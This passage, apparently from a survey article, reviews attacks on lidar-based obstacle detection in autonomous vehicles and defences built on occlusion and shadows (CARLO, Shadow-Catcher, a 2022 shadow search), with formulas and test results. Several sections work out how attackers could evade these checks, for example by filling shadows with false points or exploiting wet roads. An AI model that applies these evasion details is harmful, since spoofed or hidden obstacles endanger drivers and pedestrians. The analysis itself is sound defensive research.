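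Later work tried to make shaped objects more reliable and to test them on newer detectors and sensors. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on self-driving perception, lists AE-Morpher, a 2024 method for making such objects work better in the physical world. *LiDAttack* needs no knowledge of the detector's internals, and its experiments include PV-RCNN++, a successor to PointRCNN, and a Livox Mid-40 lidar instead of the usual Velodyne. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) brings earlier methods into one framework, partly because their test procedures differed, and reports that a simulated object still worked on a small car after it was printed.

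*OBJVanish* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that one shape could fool every system. In the CARLA driving simulator, changing the properties of a single object did not produce an attack that worked across detectors, but combinations of several objects affected most of them. The paper's attack therefore generates a person together with accompanying objects. This fits earlier findings that Tu's single shapes transferred poorly and Zhu's attack often needed more than one object.

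### Retraining and filtering

A detector may miss a car because it has never seen such a load on a roof, so one remedy is to include similar loads in its training data. Tu and colleagues retrained PIXOR on scenes in which random cars carried randomly shaped objects. They then optimised a new shape against the retrained detector, to test it against an attacker who adapts. The attack's success rate fell from 77.3% to 14.4%. Adversarial training, in which the attack shape keeps changing along with the detector, lowered it to 10.8%. PIXOR's average precision on normal scenes barely changed, going from 74.4% to 74.9% with the first method and 74.0% with the second. Attacks using canoes still succeeded almost 20% of the time under both methods.

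Retraining helped less against Zhu's attack. After random clusters of points were added around cars in the training data, the attack still succeeded 75% of the time. Training the detector to stay confident when points appear near a car's edges lowered the rate to 34%, but an attacker who searched more positions raised it to 59%. Zhu and colleagues also found that training with more such positions can make the detector less accurate when there is no attack. One likely reason retraining worked better against Tu's attack is that it uses a single object in a fixed place, so random examples cover most of what the attacker could do, whereas several objects can be arranged around a car in many more ways.

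The 2021 team tried filtering the sensor data before it reached the networks, hoping to remove the small irregularities that the attack relies on. Of the four methods tested, median smoothing, which replaces each value with the median of the values around it, worked best. It reduced the success rate of the adversarial cone from 100% to 66% without affecting detection of the normal cone, but heavier filtering eventually hid the normal cone too. The attack had not been designed to get past the filters, and the researchers note that adaptive attackers are known to defeat all four. The team also retrained the camera network, which left the attack with a success rate of 69%. They could not retrain Apollo's lidar network because Baidu had not released its training data, so whether retraining would protect it against the cone remains untested.

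Retraining also works only for the kinds of object it includes. Training a detector to recognise cars with furniture on the roof does not teach it to recognise a dented cone or a block of debris in the road.

### The points and the shadow stay in the scan

However the attacker shapes an object, it has to reflect the laser and block it. In most of the 2021 simulations, the one-metre cone stood 7 m ahead. For a lidar at KITTI's height of 1.73 m, the cone's shadow on a flat road is 7 × 1 / (1.73 − 1), or about 9.6 m long. If the lasers are evenly spaced, the shadow interrupts 18 or 19 of the rings they trace on the road. The pulses missing from the road have hit the cone, which by a rough calculation returns about 400 points. Moving the cone's surface by 3 cm hardly changes these figures.

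Apollo had all these points and still reported nothing, because it groups points based on its network's output. According to the 2019 paper, Apollo forms a cluster only from cells that the network scores as likely to contain an obstacle, then discards the cluster if the network's average confidence is too low. DBSCAN groups points by distance alone, so it should find the cone easily, and a planner can avoid a metre-high object without a label for it.

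The shadow adds evidence that these points come from something solid, but it doesn't show that the detector has made a mistake. Walls, lamp posts and dense hedges also cast shadows, and a detector that detects only road users draws no boxes around them. A check would have to determine whether the object is in the car's path and large enough to matter.

In Tu's attack, the object that hides the car also enlarges its shadow. If that object, on top of a 1.5 m tall car, reaches a height of 2 m, its top is higher than KITTI's lidar, so the strip of shadow behind it extends beyond the sensor's range. In Zhu's attack, the car keeps its own shadow, and the drones block only a few additional rays.

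However, these shadows are partly missing from the simulated scans. Cao's renderer deletes the background points that the new object would block, but Tu and colleagues added the object's points to the original scan without deleting any, and Zhu and colleagues did the same in their digital tests. The resulting scans can contain two points on one ray, one on the new object and one behind it, which a lidar set to record a single return could not produce. (*A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024), which attaches random objects to vehicles, does model this blocking.) The extra background points may make little difference to a detector that ignores empty space, but a shadow check could flag the scan because of this simulation error, which a real rooftop object would not cause.

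## 2020 to 2021: occlusion and shadows as a test for objects that are not there

The first checks based on blocked laser rays detected ghost objects, not hidden ones. A ghost consists of false points in an empty place, so most of the lidar's rays pass through the box that the detector has drawn there and return from the road beyond it, whereas a real car would have stopped them. A program can measure this difference in the point cloud without knowing how the attacker fooled the detector.

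Detectors make little use of occlusion, which is why the fake cars that Sun and colleagues copied from partly hidden cars could fool them. Sun and colleagues also took the points of 100 cars more than 30 m away and moved them to a clear spot close ahead. All three detectors tested still reported every car, usually with almost the same confidence.

### Counting the rays that get through

CARLO, the defence that Sun and colleagues proposed against such ghosts, tests every box from the detector and deletes those that fail. Its quick test, laser penetration detection, looks at the frustum, here the wedge of rays that run from the lidar through the box and on to whatever lies beyond. It calculates

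g = N_behind / (N_front + N_inside + N_behind)

where the three counts are the points in front of the box, inside it and behind it. Suppose that 2,000 rays cross the place where a car is supposed to be, and that an attacker has put 60 false points there. If 1,500 of the other rays return from the road or from objects farther away, g is 1,500 / 1,560, or 96%. A real car stops most of the rays, so its g should be much lower.

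This test takes about 5 ms per box, but a detector's boxes never fit perfectly. When Sun and colleagues allowed for errors in the boxes, the values of g for real and false cars overlapped, mainly because of points from the road surface. CARLO therefore uses g to classify only the clear cases and passes the doubtful boxes to a slower test.

The slower test, free-space detection, divides the box into cells 25 cm on each side. A cell counts as free if a ray crosses it on the way to a recorded point. The test calculates

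f = free cells / all cells in the box

Lidar rays stop at a real car's bodywork, so the cells behind it are not free. In a ghost, rays pass between the false points and cross the whole box. The values of f for real and false cars remained distinct even with imperfect boxes. Tracing the rays took about 100 ms per vehicle, the duration of one scan by a lidar that turns ten times a second. Using this test only for doubtful boxes reduced the average to 8.5 ms.

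CARLO cut the attack's success rate from over 95% to below 9.5% when the ghosts were 5 to 8 m ahead and the attacker used the maximum of 200 points. The average success rate fell to 5.5% when attacks with fewer points were included. At least 99.5% of the boxes CARLO deleted were false, and the few real cars among them were all at least 40 m away. CARLO also removed some of the detectors' ordinary mistakes, such as a flower bed reported as a vehicle, so average precision on normal scenes rose slightly.

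Sun and colleagues then tested an adaptive attacker, who knows about CARLO and tries to make the detector draw a smaller box. The attack failed, but the attacker could only rotate and shift the false points as a group, which hardly changes the size of the box. An attacker able to place each point separately might do better. They acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may appear. They also give a limit of about 1,500 false points, at which a ghost would resemble a real car so closely that software could not tell them apart, and the safest reaction would be to brake.

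(The same paper describes a second defence, called SVF, that builds the idea into the detector. A network first scores each point in the lidar's own front view, where an object and whatever blocks it appear side by side. This lowered the average success rate to 2.3%, but the detector needs retraining, and the average precision of PointPillars on moderately difficult cars fell from 76.9% to 74.1%. Hau and colleagues object that this loss of accuracy may be more dangerous than the ghosts.)

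### Why pedestrians are harder

Sun and colleagues evaluated CARLO only on cars, because the detectors were not yet good enough at finding pedestrians and cyclists. Hau and colleagues wrote their own version and tested it on pedestrians.

They compared g for real pedestrians in KITTI with g for 200 false ones 6 m ahead. The two groups' values overlapped between 0.5 and 0.8. A pedestrian's frustum contains few points, so a few stray measurements can change g a lot. An attacker could also lower g by adding points to the frustum.

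Free-space detection did no better. Hau and colleagues placed the points of 60 real pedestrians 6 m ahead, once in full and once thinned to 60 points each. The detector Point-GNN classified all the thinned ones as pedestrians, and f was zero for most of the pedestrians in both groups. This is probably because a pedestrian's box is small. At Sun's cell size, a box 0.8 m long, 0.6 m wide and 1.7 m high holds only about 50 cells, compared with about 600 for a small car's box. A few dozen points can therefore leave hardly any of the pedestrian's cells free.

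Pedestrians are also easier to imitate completely than cars. In KITTI, the average labelled pedestrian has 206 points and the average cyclist 174, close to the 200 available to the attacker, while the average car has 478.

### Working out where the shadow should be

Hau and colleagues built Shadow-Catcher to cover small objects as well. Like CARLO, it works with any detector and takes the detector's boxes and the original point cloud as input. It works out the region that each boxed object should shade and examines the position of every point inside that region, whereas CARLO's laser penetration detection only counts the points behind a box.

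Shadow-Catcher uses a map seen from above, with the lidar at the origin. A line from the lidar to a corner of the box at (x, y) has the slope y/x. Shadow-Catcher calculates this slope for all four corners, and the lines with the smallest and largest slopes form the sides of the shadow. For example, if a car 1.8 m wide is directly ahead, with its near end 8 m from the lidar and its far end 12 m away, the slopes are ±0.113 for the near corners and ±0.075 for the far ones. The near corners therefore set the sides, and the shadow is 4.5 m wide at 20 m from the lidar. The shadow's length depends on the heights of the object and the lidar, according to the formula given earlier.

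Hau and colleagues compared these regions with 597 shadows they had drawn by hand and found a median overlap (IoU) of 0.76. Some of the difference arises because the boxes are larger than the objects inside them, which makes the regions too large. The edges of a region can therefore contain road points even when the object is real.

Branches, road signs and tall vehicles behind a lower object also cause errors, because their points can appear inside its shadow on the map. Hau and colleagues tried two remedies. One keeps only the space below the ray that grazes the top of the object. The other keeps only a thin layer above the ground, whatever the object's height. They tested layers from 0.1 to 0.6 m thick, and 0.2 m worked best. A layer that thin contains little except returns from the road, which a real object should have blocked.

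### Scoring the points inside it

A rule that a real shadow must be completely empty would reject many real objects because of a few stray points. Shadow-Catcher instead gives each point a weight that depends on its position. Let s be how far along the shadow the point lies, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Let m be how far it lies from the centre line, from 0 on the line to 1 at the side. The weights are

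w_start = exp((ln 0.5 / α) · s)

w_mid = exp((ln 0.5 / α) · m)

where α controls how fast they fall. The lowest value that either can take is w_min = exp(ln 0.5 / α). For a shadow with T points, the anomaly score is

score = (Σ w_start · w_mid − T · w_min²) / (T · (1 − w_min²))

The subtraction and division rescale the result so that it runs from 0 to 1. With α = 0.5, chosen here only for illustration, w_min is 0.25, and a shadow containing a single point gets these scores:

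| Position of the point | w_start · w_mid | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the centre line | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 |
| A quarter of the way along the centre line | 0.71 × 1 = 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Halfway along and halfway to the side | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.2 |
| At a far corner | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.06 | 0 |

Points close behind the object count most toward the shadow's score because a real object should block the rays there most reliably. Points near the sides count little because the shadow region is often too wide. Shadow-Catcher accepts an object as real if its shadow scores less than 0.2, a threshold Hau and colleagues chose as the best compromise between catching ghosts and accepting real objects.

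Dividing by T makes the score an average, so it hardly reflects how many points there are. With α = 0.5, points spread evenly over the whole region would score about 0.25, whether there are 50 or 1,000, while a single point at the start of the centre line scores 1. Averaging also lets points near the far corners reduce the effect of a suspicious one. If the shadow is empty, T = 0 and the formula gives no value, so a program has to treat that case separately and accept the object.

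As a result, an attacker can make Shadow-Catcher flag a real car as suspicious by adding one false point in the right place. If the system then deleted the car as a ghost, the attacker could use the defence to hide obstacles. Hau and colleagues call this an invalidation attack. To resist it, Shadow-Catcher needs a second step that checks how many points lie in the shadow and how they group together.

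### Distinguishing ghosts from real objects with false points behind them

The lidar still measures the road behind a ghost, so the supposed shadow contains many points in several regular groups. The region behind a real object under an invalidation attack should be mostly empty apart from the points the attacker added. Shadow-Catcher runs the clustering algorithm DBSCAN on each suspicious shadow and passes the number of clusters and the average number of points per cluster to a classifier. If the classifier finds the pattern of a ghost, the system rejects the object. Otherwise it keeps the object and reports an invalidation attack.

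Of 2,202 shadows of real objects, 86.2% contained no cluster, compared with 4.4% of 543 ghost shadows. Hau and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier on such data, with accuracies from 96.0% to 97.4%. They chose a support vector machine, which here draws a curved boundary between the two groups. It was 96.5% accurate and separated the groups best over the range of possible thresholds. Since four out of five shadows in the data belonged to real objects, always answering "real" would have been 80% accurate.

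For the invalidation attack, Hau and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the classifier and can place false points anywhere in the shadow. If the shadow already contains n₀ points and the attacker adds n_p, they treat the possible results as satisfying

n₀ + n_p = N_c · ρ_c

where N_c is the number of clusters and ρ_c the average number of points in each. From an empty shadow, 200 false points could form ten clusters of 20, for example, or 20 clusters of ten. Every combination that up to 200 points could produce stayed on the side of the boundary where the classifier keeps the object. Hau and colleagues therefore describe Shadow-Catcher as robust against the strongest spoofing known at the time. (Attackers later gained much larger point budgets.)

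This result holds for shadows that start empty. The other 14% of real shadows already contained clusters, and 4.6% had ten or more, so an attacker would probably need fewer false points to make them resemble a ghost's shadow. Hau and colleagues note that attackers could exploit these shadows for invalidation attacks.

The analysis also considers only the shadow, but on a real lidar the attack would change the object too. Every ray into the shadow hits the object first, so if the lidar records only one return per ray, each false point in the shadow replaces a true point on the object. An invalidation attack with many points would then work partly like the Object Removal Attack and might make the detector miss the object before any shadow check began, which the two-number classifier could not prevent.

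### The evidence for shadows and for the check

The method assumes that real objects have recognisable shadows. To test this, Hau and colleagues looked for a shadow behind each of the 607 labelled objects in 120 randomly chosen KITTI scenes. They found one for 597 of them (98%). Shadows were present for 439 of 444 cars, all 17 cyclists and 41 of 45 pedestrians, the lowest rate. The exceptions were cases such as a person standing in front of a vehicle, where the vehicle fills the space where the person's shadow should appear.

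These figures strongly support the claim that objects leave shadows, but the people who drew the shadows knew where the objects were. An automatic check also has to decide where one shadow ends and another begins, which is difficult behind a row of parked cars.

For the attack tests, Hau and colleagues took the points of real cars, pedestrians and cyclists, reduced them to what an attacker could produce (200 points within 10 degrees), and placed them 5 to 8 m ahead of the vehicle. They deleted the points that these false points would have replaced. They made 200 attacked scenes for each type of object, or 600 in total. Shadow-Catcher flagged 94% of the false objects and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the real ones, for an overall accuracy of 94%. Its results were similar for all three types of object, which was its main improvement on CARLO.

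Most of the missed ghosts stood where the lidar had recorded no road points even before the attack, so the region behind them was already empty. An empty region therefore does not show that an object is real, although points in the region are evidence that it is not.

Most of the false alarms occurred when a real object stood in front of a larger one, whose points fell into the expected shadow. Hau and colleagues consider these errors rare, and not very dangerous because the system would still accept the larger object. But if a pedestrian steps out in front of a parked van and the system accepts only the van, the car may plan a path around the van and hit the pedestrian.

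The 120 hand-checked scenes had about five objects each, so at an error rate of 6.9%, a car would wrongly flag a real object in roughly one scan out of three, or three to four times a second. The classifier for suspicious shadows should recognize many of these objects as real, though perhaps not those with a large object behind them, since that object's points may form clusters.

Tracking software also limits the harm from an occasional wrong rejection. According to *Exorcising "Wraith"* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a typical tracker accepts a new object after six consecutive frames but drops a tracked one only after 60 frames without a match, which is two seconds at 30 frames per second. The harm is greater if the system keeps rejecting the same object, either because of what stands behind it or because an attacker keeps adding points to its shadow.

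The tests also used more accurate boxes than a detector would produce on the road. Hau and colleagues used KITTI's hand-drawn labels for the real objects and the known positions of the ghosts, so the results don't reflect detector errors, such as a wrong box height that changes the length of the shadow.

Speed was less of a problem, since Shadow-Catcher took an average of 3 to 6 ms for a real object and 17 to 20 ms for a ghost on an ordinary desktop processor. Ghosts took longer because only suspicious shadows go through the clustering step. Hau and colleagues report that Shadow-Catcher is at least 2.17 times as fast as CARLO, but they compare its worst case for a ghost car, 46.6 ms, with the 100 ms that free-space detection, one part of CARLO, takes by itself. CARLO as a whole takes 8.5 ms per vehicle, which would make Shadow-Catcher faster on real cars and slower on ghosts, although the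 two groups used different hardware.

### Why the check works only at short range

Each false point removes the true road point on its ray, so a ghost with enough points has a shadow too. The number needed depends on how many rays a real object in that place would block, and a real object would return one point for each ray it blocks.

Hau and colleagues counted these points in the KITTI data. They also counted the road points in a patch measuring 2 m by 2 m in an open area. These are the averages:

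| Distance from the lidar | Road patch | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 1,295 | 4,858 | 1,187 | 1,718 |
| 5–10 m | 859 | 2,040 | 455 | 651 |
| 10–15 m | 288 | 865 | 207 | 263 |
| 15–20 m | 196 | 405 | 99 | 125 |
| 20–25 m | 103 | 208 | 62 | 78 |

At 5 to 10 m, a pedestrian blocks about 455 rays. If an attacker can fake only 200 points, more than half of those rays still reach the road, and their returns reveal that the pedestrian is fake. At 10 to 15 m, a pedestrian blocks only 207 rays, so the same attacker can imitate almost the entire figure and its shadow. For a car, 200 points are enough from 20 to 25 m.

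Hau and colleagues therefore put the effective range of Shadow-Catcher at 10 m and call this conservative. By their counts, the check might work on false cars up to about 20 m away, but they tested it only with ghosts at 5 to 8 m. The 94% they measured does not directly show how quickly performance falls near the limit.

They consider 10 m enough because the attacks known at the time were meant to make a false object appear directly in front of the car and force a sudden reaction. But on a fast road, a false pedestrian 20 or 30 m ahead could also cause emergency braking. A lidar with more lasers would extend the range, because a real object would block more rays and an attacker would have to produce more false points to imitate it.

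Hau and colleagues concede that no defence would be viable against an attacker who can match the density of the lidar's points. Sun and colleagues describe the same limit for CARLO. If every ray that a real object would block carries a convincing false return, a scan with a ghost looks the same as a scan with a real object. No calculation on that scan alone can tell them apart, so detecting the ghost would require other evidence, such as camera images or earlier scans.

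### What other researchers found

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote their own versions of CARLO and Shadow-Catcher because no source code was available. For the usual ghosts near the front of the car, their CARLO results agreed with those of Sun and colleagues. When they tested Shadow-Catcher under assumptions they considered realistic, it did worse than its creators had reported.

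They also introduced an attack that places false points in line with a real vehicle, along the frustum that leads to it. A camera can't measure distance from a single image, so the image remains consistent with the false position. All eight detection systems they tested were vulnerable, including five that combined lidar with a camera. The attack could add an object, hide a real one or shift its apparent position, and it worked both close to the car and at long range.

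According to the paper, this attack is also stealthy against the existing defences. It could get past a shadow check, for example, by placing the false car behind a real one. The real car blocks the laser, so there are no lidar points from the road behind the false car, just as there would be none if the false car were real.

A later comparison is less favourable to both defences. Xiao and colleagues tested earlier methods against three kinds of attack and found that the best of them removed fewer than 30% of the false cars. Their own method removed at least 70% in most cases. It divides each object into small vertical columns, uses a network to judge each column given how many points a real object should have at that distance, and then takes a majority vote.

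Xiao and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and one of their attacks used a specially shaped physical object, which neither CARLO nor Shadow-Catcher was designed to detect, instead of false pulses. Their comparison is therefore only weak evidence about the 94% that Hau and colleagues measured. Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt Shadow-Catcher and got a lower result, which is more direct evidence that the figure depends on the test conditions. The 94% is best understood as a result for one kind of ghost, at close range and with accurate boxes.

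### An obstacle without a box

Both checks can only accept or reject boxes that the detector has reported, so neither can find an obstacle that the detector has missed. CARLO needs a box to define the frustum, and Shadow-Catcher needs the box's corners and height to calculate the shadow. If Apollo reports nothing where a reshaped traffic cone stands, neither program examines the cone's points or the shadow it casts in the point cloud. The same is true if an attacker has moved or erased the obstacle's returns.

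The shadow does not depend on the box, so a program can also start with the shadow. In *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Hau and Demetriou (2022) searched the point cloud for empty regions and then looked for the obstacles that had caused them.

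## 2022: searching for shadows to find obstacles the detector missed

The search covers a strip of road in front of the car, 10 m wide and 30 m long. It can locate an obstacle but can't tell what kind of object it is. Hau and Demetriou describe five steps:

1. Take the lidar points in a thin layer at ground level and divide the layer into cubes with sides of 0.3 m.
2. Find the cubes that contain no points and group neighbouring ones with the clustering algorithm DBSCAN. Each group is a possible shadow.
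3. Draw a narrow frustum from the lidar to each empty cube and collect the points inside it. They may belong to whatever blocked the laser.
4. Discard the points that lie inside the detector's boxes, because the car already knows about those objects.
5. Group the remaining points with DBSCAN and draw a box around each group. Each of these boxes marks an unidentified obstacle.

### Following one hidden car

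Suppose a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high is directly ahead, with its near end 8 m from the lidar and its far end 12 m away. An attack has made the detector miss the car without changing its lidar points.

With the lidar at KITTI's height of 1.73 m, the formula gives a shadow 78 m long, which is long enough to cover the road behind the car up to the end of the strip. If the layer is one cube thick, the strip holds about 3,300 cubes, and about 950 of them lie in this shadow.

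A ray aimed at a cube 20 m away hits the rear of the car about 1 m above the road, so the frustum to that cube contains points from that part of the car. Frustums to nearer cubes contain points lower on the rear, and those to farther cubes contain points higher up. The fourth step keeps all these points because the detector drew no box around the car. The points are close together, so the last step groups them into one obstacle about 8 m ahead.

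Hau and Demetriou show a similar scene from KITTI, with a single car in front. All the empty cubes formed one group, but the method found three obstacles: the car, a road divider and the post of a traffic light. Shadows often merge like this, especially on a street with parked cars. The method can still find each obstacle because it separates them by their points, not by the outlines of their shadows.

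### Results without an attack

The strip contained 10,426 labelled objects across 7,480 KITTI scenes, and the method matched 10,259 of them (98.4%) to an empty region. Hau and Demetriou explain that the other 167 stood near the edge of the strip, so their shadows fell outside it.

This experiment used normal scenes with all the labels in place. An object counted as matched if the points collected from the frustums lay inside its labelled box. The 98.4% result therefore shows that empty regions can be traced back to the objects in front of them, but it is weaker evidence that the method is secure against attacks.

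To test hiding, Hau and Demetriou deleted an object's label and treated the object as one the detector had missed, instead of running an attack. They left the object's points and shadow untouched. They report how accurately the method located these objects, but not what share it found. The share is probably high, since the geometry is the same, but an object also needs enough points to form a group in the last step.

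Seen from above, the boxes around the hidden objects overlapped the labelled ones by an average of only 33.2% (IoU). Under KITTI's rules, a box with this overlap would count as a miss. Hau and Demetriou attribute the low figure to DBSCAN, which treats outlying points as noise and so makes the boxes too small. Another likely reason is that a lidar behind a car measures mainly the car's rear. A box around the last 1.3 m of a 4 m car would overlap the full box by 33%.

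The distance to an obstacle matters more than its length for avoiding a collision. The near edge of the box was off by 1.8 m on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4 m, so some errors must have been several metres. If a box contains only some of an object's points and nothing else, its near edge can't be closer to the car than the true one, so any error makes the obstacle seem farther away than it is.

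The paper gives a false positive rate of 11.9% without saying what it is a percentage of. There were about 1,400 false positives if it is a share of all the obstacles the method reported, or about 1,240 if it is relative to the number of labelled objects. Either way, a car that scans ten times a second would get between one and two per second, often from the same structure repeatedly. Hau and Demetriou say the false positives were common roadside objects such as dividers and traffic lights. A car should avoid those too, so they are errors only if one takes every obstacle without a box as a sign of an attack.

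The labels also made the task easier than it would be on the road. Every object except the hidden one had a correct box, but a real detector misses some ordinary cars and draws some boxes too small. Even without an attacker, the search would report the missed cars and any points that stuck out of the small boxes.

The method took 36.5 seconds per scene on a six-core desktop processor, most of it spent on the two rounds of DBSCAN. In that time, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 500 m, far beyond the 30 m strip. Shadow-Catcher needs only milliseconds per object because it searches only the area indicated by the detector's box. Hau and Demetriou concede that their program is too slow for driving and suggest using it to analyse recordings afterwards.

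### What the shadow adds to plain clustering

The search needs the lidar points on the obstacle itself. Those points and the shadow, which is a gap in the points on the road, come from the same rays, so a program that has found the obstacle's points gains little by also finding the shadow.

Hau and Demetriou discuss this alternative. Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, finds objects by grouping nearby points in a thinned-out copy of the point cloud. A program could flag any group that has no box from the detector. They agree this would be straightforward, but defend the shadow as a new perspective that may help people interpret anomalies. This claim is modest, and their experiments include no comparison with Autoware.

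The search may not depend much on shadows. If the lasers are evenly spaced, the rings they trace on the road are more than 0.3 m apart at distances beyond about 8 m, so whole cubes fit between the rings and are empty even on a bare road. By a rough count, these empty cubes make up more than half of the strip. The second step marks them as possible shadows along with the real shadows.

This does no harm on a bare road, because the frustums to these cubes contain no points. But if a car stands in front of such a cube, and the frustum is about as wide as the cube, some of the car's points will lie in the frustum. The search would then find the car even if false points filled the rest of its shadow. In effect, the method collects everything between the lidar and an unmeasured patch of road, which includes nearly every object on the strip.

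The frustums do filter out objects that are too high to block any road in the strip. A ray aimed at the far end of the strip is 1.15 m above the road at a distance of 10 m, and 0.58 m above it at 20 m. An object entirely above that ray blocks none of the strip, so the search ignores bridges, overhead signs and branches without the separate height rule that plain clustering would need. The same filter could delay the detection of a load that sticks out high from the back of a truck, because the car would have to come closer before the load blocked any road in the strip.

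*Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, also from 2022, uses a simpler method, without shadows or a neural network. It follows the points in one vertical slice of the scan outward from the car and examines the angle of the line from each point to the next. This angle is close to zero on a flat road and 90 degrees on the front of a box, so a sharp change means that the points have moved from the road onto an obstacle. The program has to compare three consecutive points, and it assumes that the first point in the slice lies on the ground.

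The rule is simple enough that engineers can calculate in advance how high an obstacle must be for the program to detect it at a given distance. *Perception Simplex* (2022) applies the same analysis to collision avoidance when the main obstacle detection fails. No comparable calculation exists for a neural detector or for the shadow search. An object shaped to confuse a neural network would have no special effect on the angle rule, which doesn't depend on learned patterns. False pulses that move the obstacle's points could still make the rule fail.

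A shadow would be most useful where the obstacle's own points are missing. *Autonomous Vehicle Navigation with LIDAR using Path Planning* (2022) notes that a dark surface can absorb the pulse, so that the lidar misses the obstacle. Such an obstacle still hides the road behind it from the lidar, but plain clustering has no points to group. The 2022 search also misses the obstacle, because it marks the empty cubes but finds no points in their frustums.

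Hau and Demetriou propose a version that would save time by locating obstacles from their shadows alone, without collecting and grouping the points in front of the shadows. It could also find obstacles that have no points in the point cloud, which plain clustering can't do, but it would then have to distinguish shadows from all the other empty patches on a road.

### False points in the shadow

The 2022 paper assumes that hiding attacks leave the obstacle's shadow unchanged. This is correct for shaped objects. For the Object Removal Attack, which uses false pulses to move an obstacle's points, Hau and Demetriou argue that the points move only a short distance along their rays and do not affect the shadow.

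Hau and colleagues, however, set no such limit on the random distance when they first described that attack, and the points have to leave the object's bounding box. Points on the rear of a car ahead may have to move about 4 m, into the space where the shadow lies.

Whether a moved point affects the search depends on its height. The search only looks at a thin layer near the ground, and a ray from the lidar to a lower object slopes downward. These examples use KITTI's lidar height and points that start 10 m away:

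| Original height of the point | Moved back by | Resulting height | Effect on the ground layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 5 m | 0.64 m above the road | None, because the point is above the layer |
| 0.5 m | 3 m | 0.13 m above the road | Can fill an empty cube |
| 0.5 m | 5 m | 0.12 m below the road | Probably none, but no surface of a flat road could return it |

So the attack probably fills part of the shadow by accident, though only a limited part if the object is large and nearby. Even if 200 moved points all landed in different cubes, about 750 of the 950 cubes behind the example car would stay empty.

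The loss of the obstacle's own points is a bigger problem. Hau and colleagues note that pedestrians return far fewer points than cars, and the number falls with distance. An attacker who can move up to 200 points could therefore move all the points of a pedestrian who is far enough away. The search would then collect only the moved points, if any, and would place the pedestrian too far away or dismiss the scattered points as noise. The experiment on KITTI could not reveal this weakness because it deleted labels and left every point in place.

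An adaptive attacker could also deliberately fill the shadow with false points, a possibility that Hau and Demetriou recognise but leave to future work. To make the road behind the example car look normal, the attacker would need at least one false point in each cube that a ring would otherwise cross, or about 160 points. Attacks at the time could inject 200 points, but only across 10 degrees, and the shadow is nearly 13 degrees wide.

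An attacker could not defeat the search as published just by making the road look normal, because the empty cubes between the rings would still lead to the car. The attacker would have to fill nearly all 950 cubes, or leave too few points on the car to form a group. Adding false points in the shadow helps with both, because each one uses a ray that would otherwise have returned a point from the car.

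In 2022, the attacks that the paper considered could not produce 950 well-placed points. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues report in *Rain-Reaper* (2024) that later equipment could influence up to 4,200 points in a scan. Correcting the search for the normal gaps between rings would reduce unnecessary work, but it would also let an attacker hide the shadow with far fewer points.

### Wet roads, dark surfaces and glass

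An empty region can have a harmless cause, such as pulses that come back too weak to record. *ISETAuto* (2021), which simulates camera and lidar data for driving, treats this loss of energy as the main source of noise in a lidar's signal.

Water on the road makes such gaps much more common. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) identifies wet ground as the main cause of lost road points in the bad-weather data it uses. A film of water acts partly as a mirror, so a ray that hits it at a shallow angle mostly bounces away from the car.

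The paper's model uses the Fresnel equations, which give the share of light that a smooth surface reflects. For a lidar at KITTI's height and a smooth film of water, this share is about 35% at a distance of 10 m, 59% at 20 m and 70% at 30 m. Light that reaches the asphalt loses the same share again when it leaves the water, so the film reduces the strength of the return to about 42%, 17% and 9% of what it would otherwise be. Distance already weakens the returns from the far end of the strip, so they disappear first.

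Capraru and colleagues measured the effect in a region the same size as the one in the 2022 search. They parked a car with a VLP-16 lidar at the roadside and compared 100 scans of a wet road with 100 of a dry one. The wet road returned over 88% fewer points. For an object more than 5 m ahead, the area where its shadow would fall contained almost no points on the wet road, compared with about 300 on the dry one. The scans come from a stationary car, so they don't show how much the loss varies between road surfaces, but the size of the drop is consistent with the optics.

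A wet road alone should not make the 2022 search report an obstacle, because the search also requires points in front of the empty region. But it does make the search easy to trigger, because when most of the road has no lidar points, almost any small group of points has an empty region behind it.

Capraru, Lupu and colleagues report in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving* (2026) that the search labelled groups of false points on wet roads as hidden objects. In their experiments, about ten false points could be enough. An attacker could use this to produce so many false alarms that the check becomes useless. The evidence is preliminary because the study was still under review, and the article doesn't say how often the false alarms occurred. Emil Lupu also co-authored the 2022 search, which gives the criticism some weight.

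The 11.9% false positive rate is weak evidence of performance in such conditions, because it comes from KITTI, which Capraru and colleagues class as clear-weather data. In a 2024 doctoral thesis, *Exploiting contextual anomalies to detect perception attacks on cyber-physical systems*, Hau still calls the shadow a robust way to verify real objects. The wet-road measurements suggest that this holds mainly on dry roads.

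Rain also affects the points an obstacle returns and the estimate of ground level. *All Weather Perception* (2016), a study of tracking and classification for self-driving vehicles, found that wet objects returned fewer points, while snow-covered ones returned more. On smooth wet roads, some pulses bounced off the road on their way to or from an object. The lidar then placed the points too low, and the software estimated the ground level too low. The 2022 search uses a layer of cubes at ground level, so a similar error could put the layer under the road, where every cube would be empty.

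Glass and mirrors can leave gaps even when they are dry. *Detection and Mapping of Specular Surfaces Using Multibounce Lidar Returns* (2022) recovers such surfaces from light that has bounced two or three times, but this fails if the reflected beam never lands on a rough surface. An empty region at a mirror is dangerous if the mirror is in the car's path. Attackers can also create empty regions. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues later did this in *Invisible but Detected*, using materials that a lidar measures poorly.

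*A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) raises three objections to the 2022 search. Noise and sensor limits can create empty regions, the shadows of several objects can overlap, and an object may be hidden so that it casts no shadow. Overlapping shadows matter least, because the search separates objects by their points. An opaque object on the road always blocks some light and so casts a shadow, but the shadow can be too small to detect. A plank 10 cm high and 20 m away has a shadow about 1.2 m long. The rings at that distance are about 1.7 m apart, so the shadow may fall entirely between two of them.

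### Ditches

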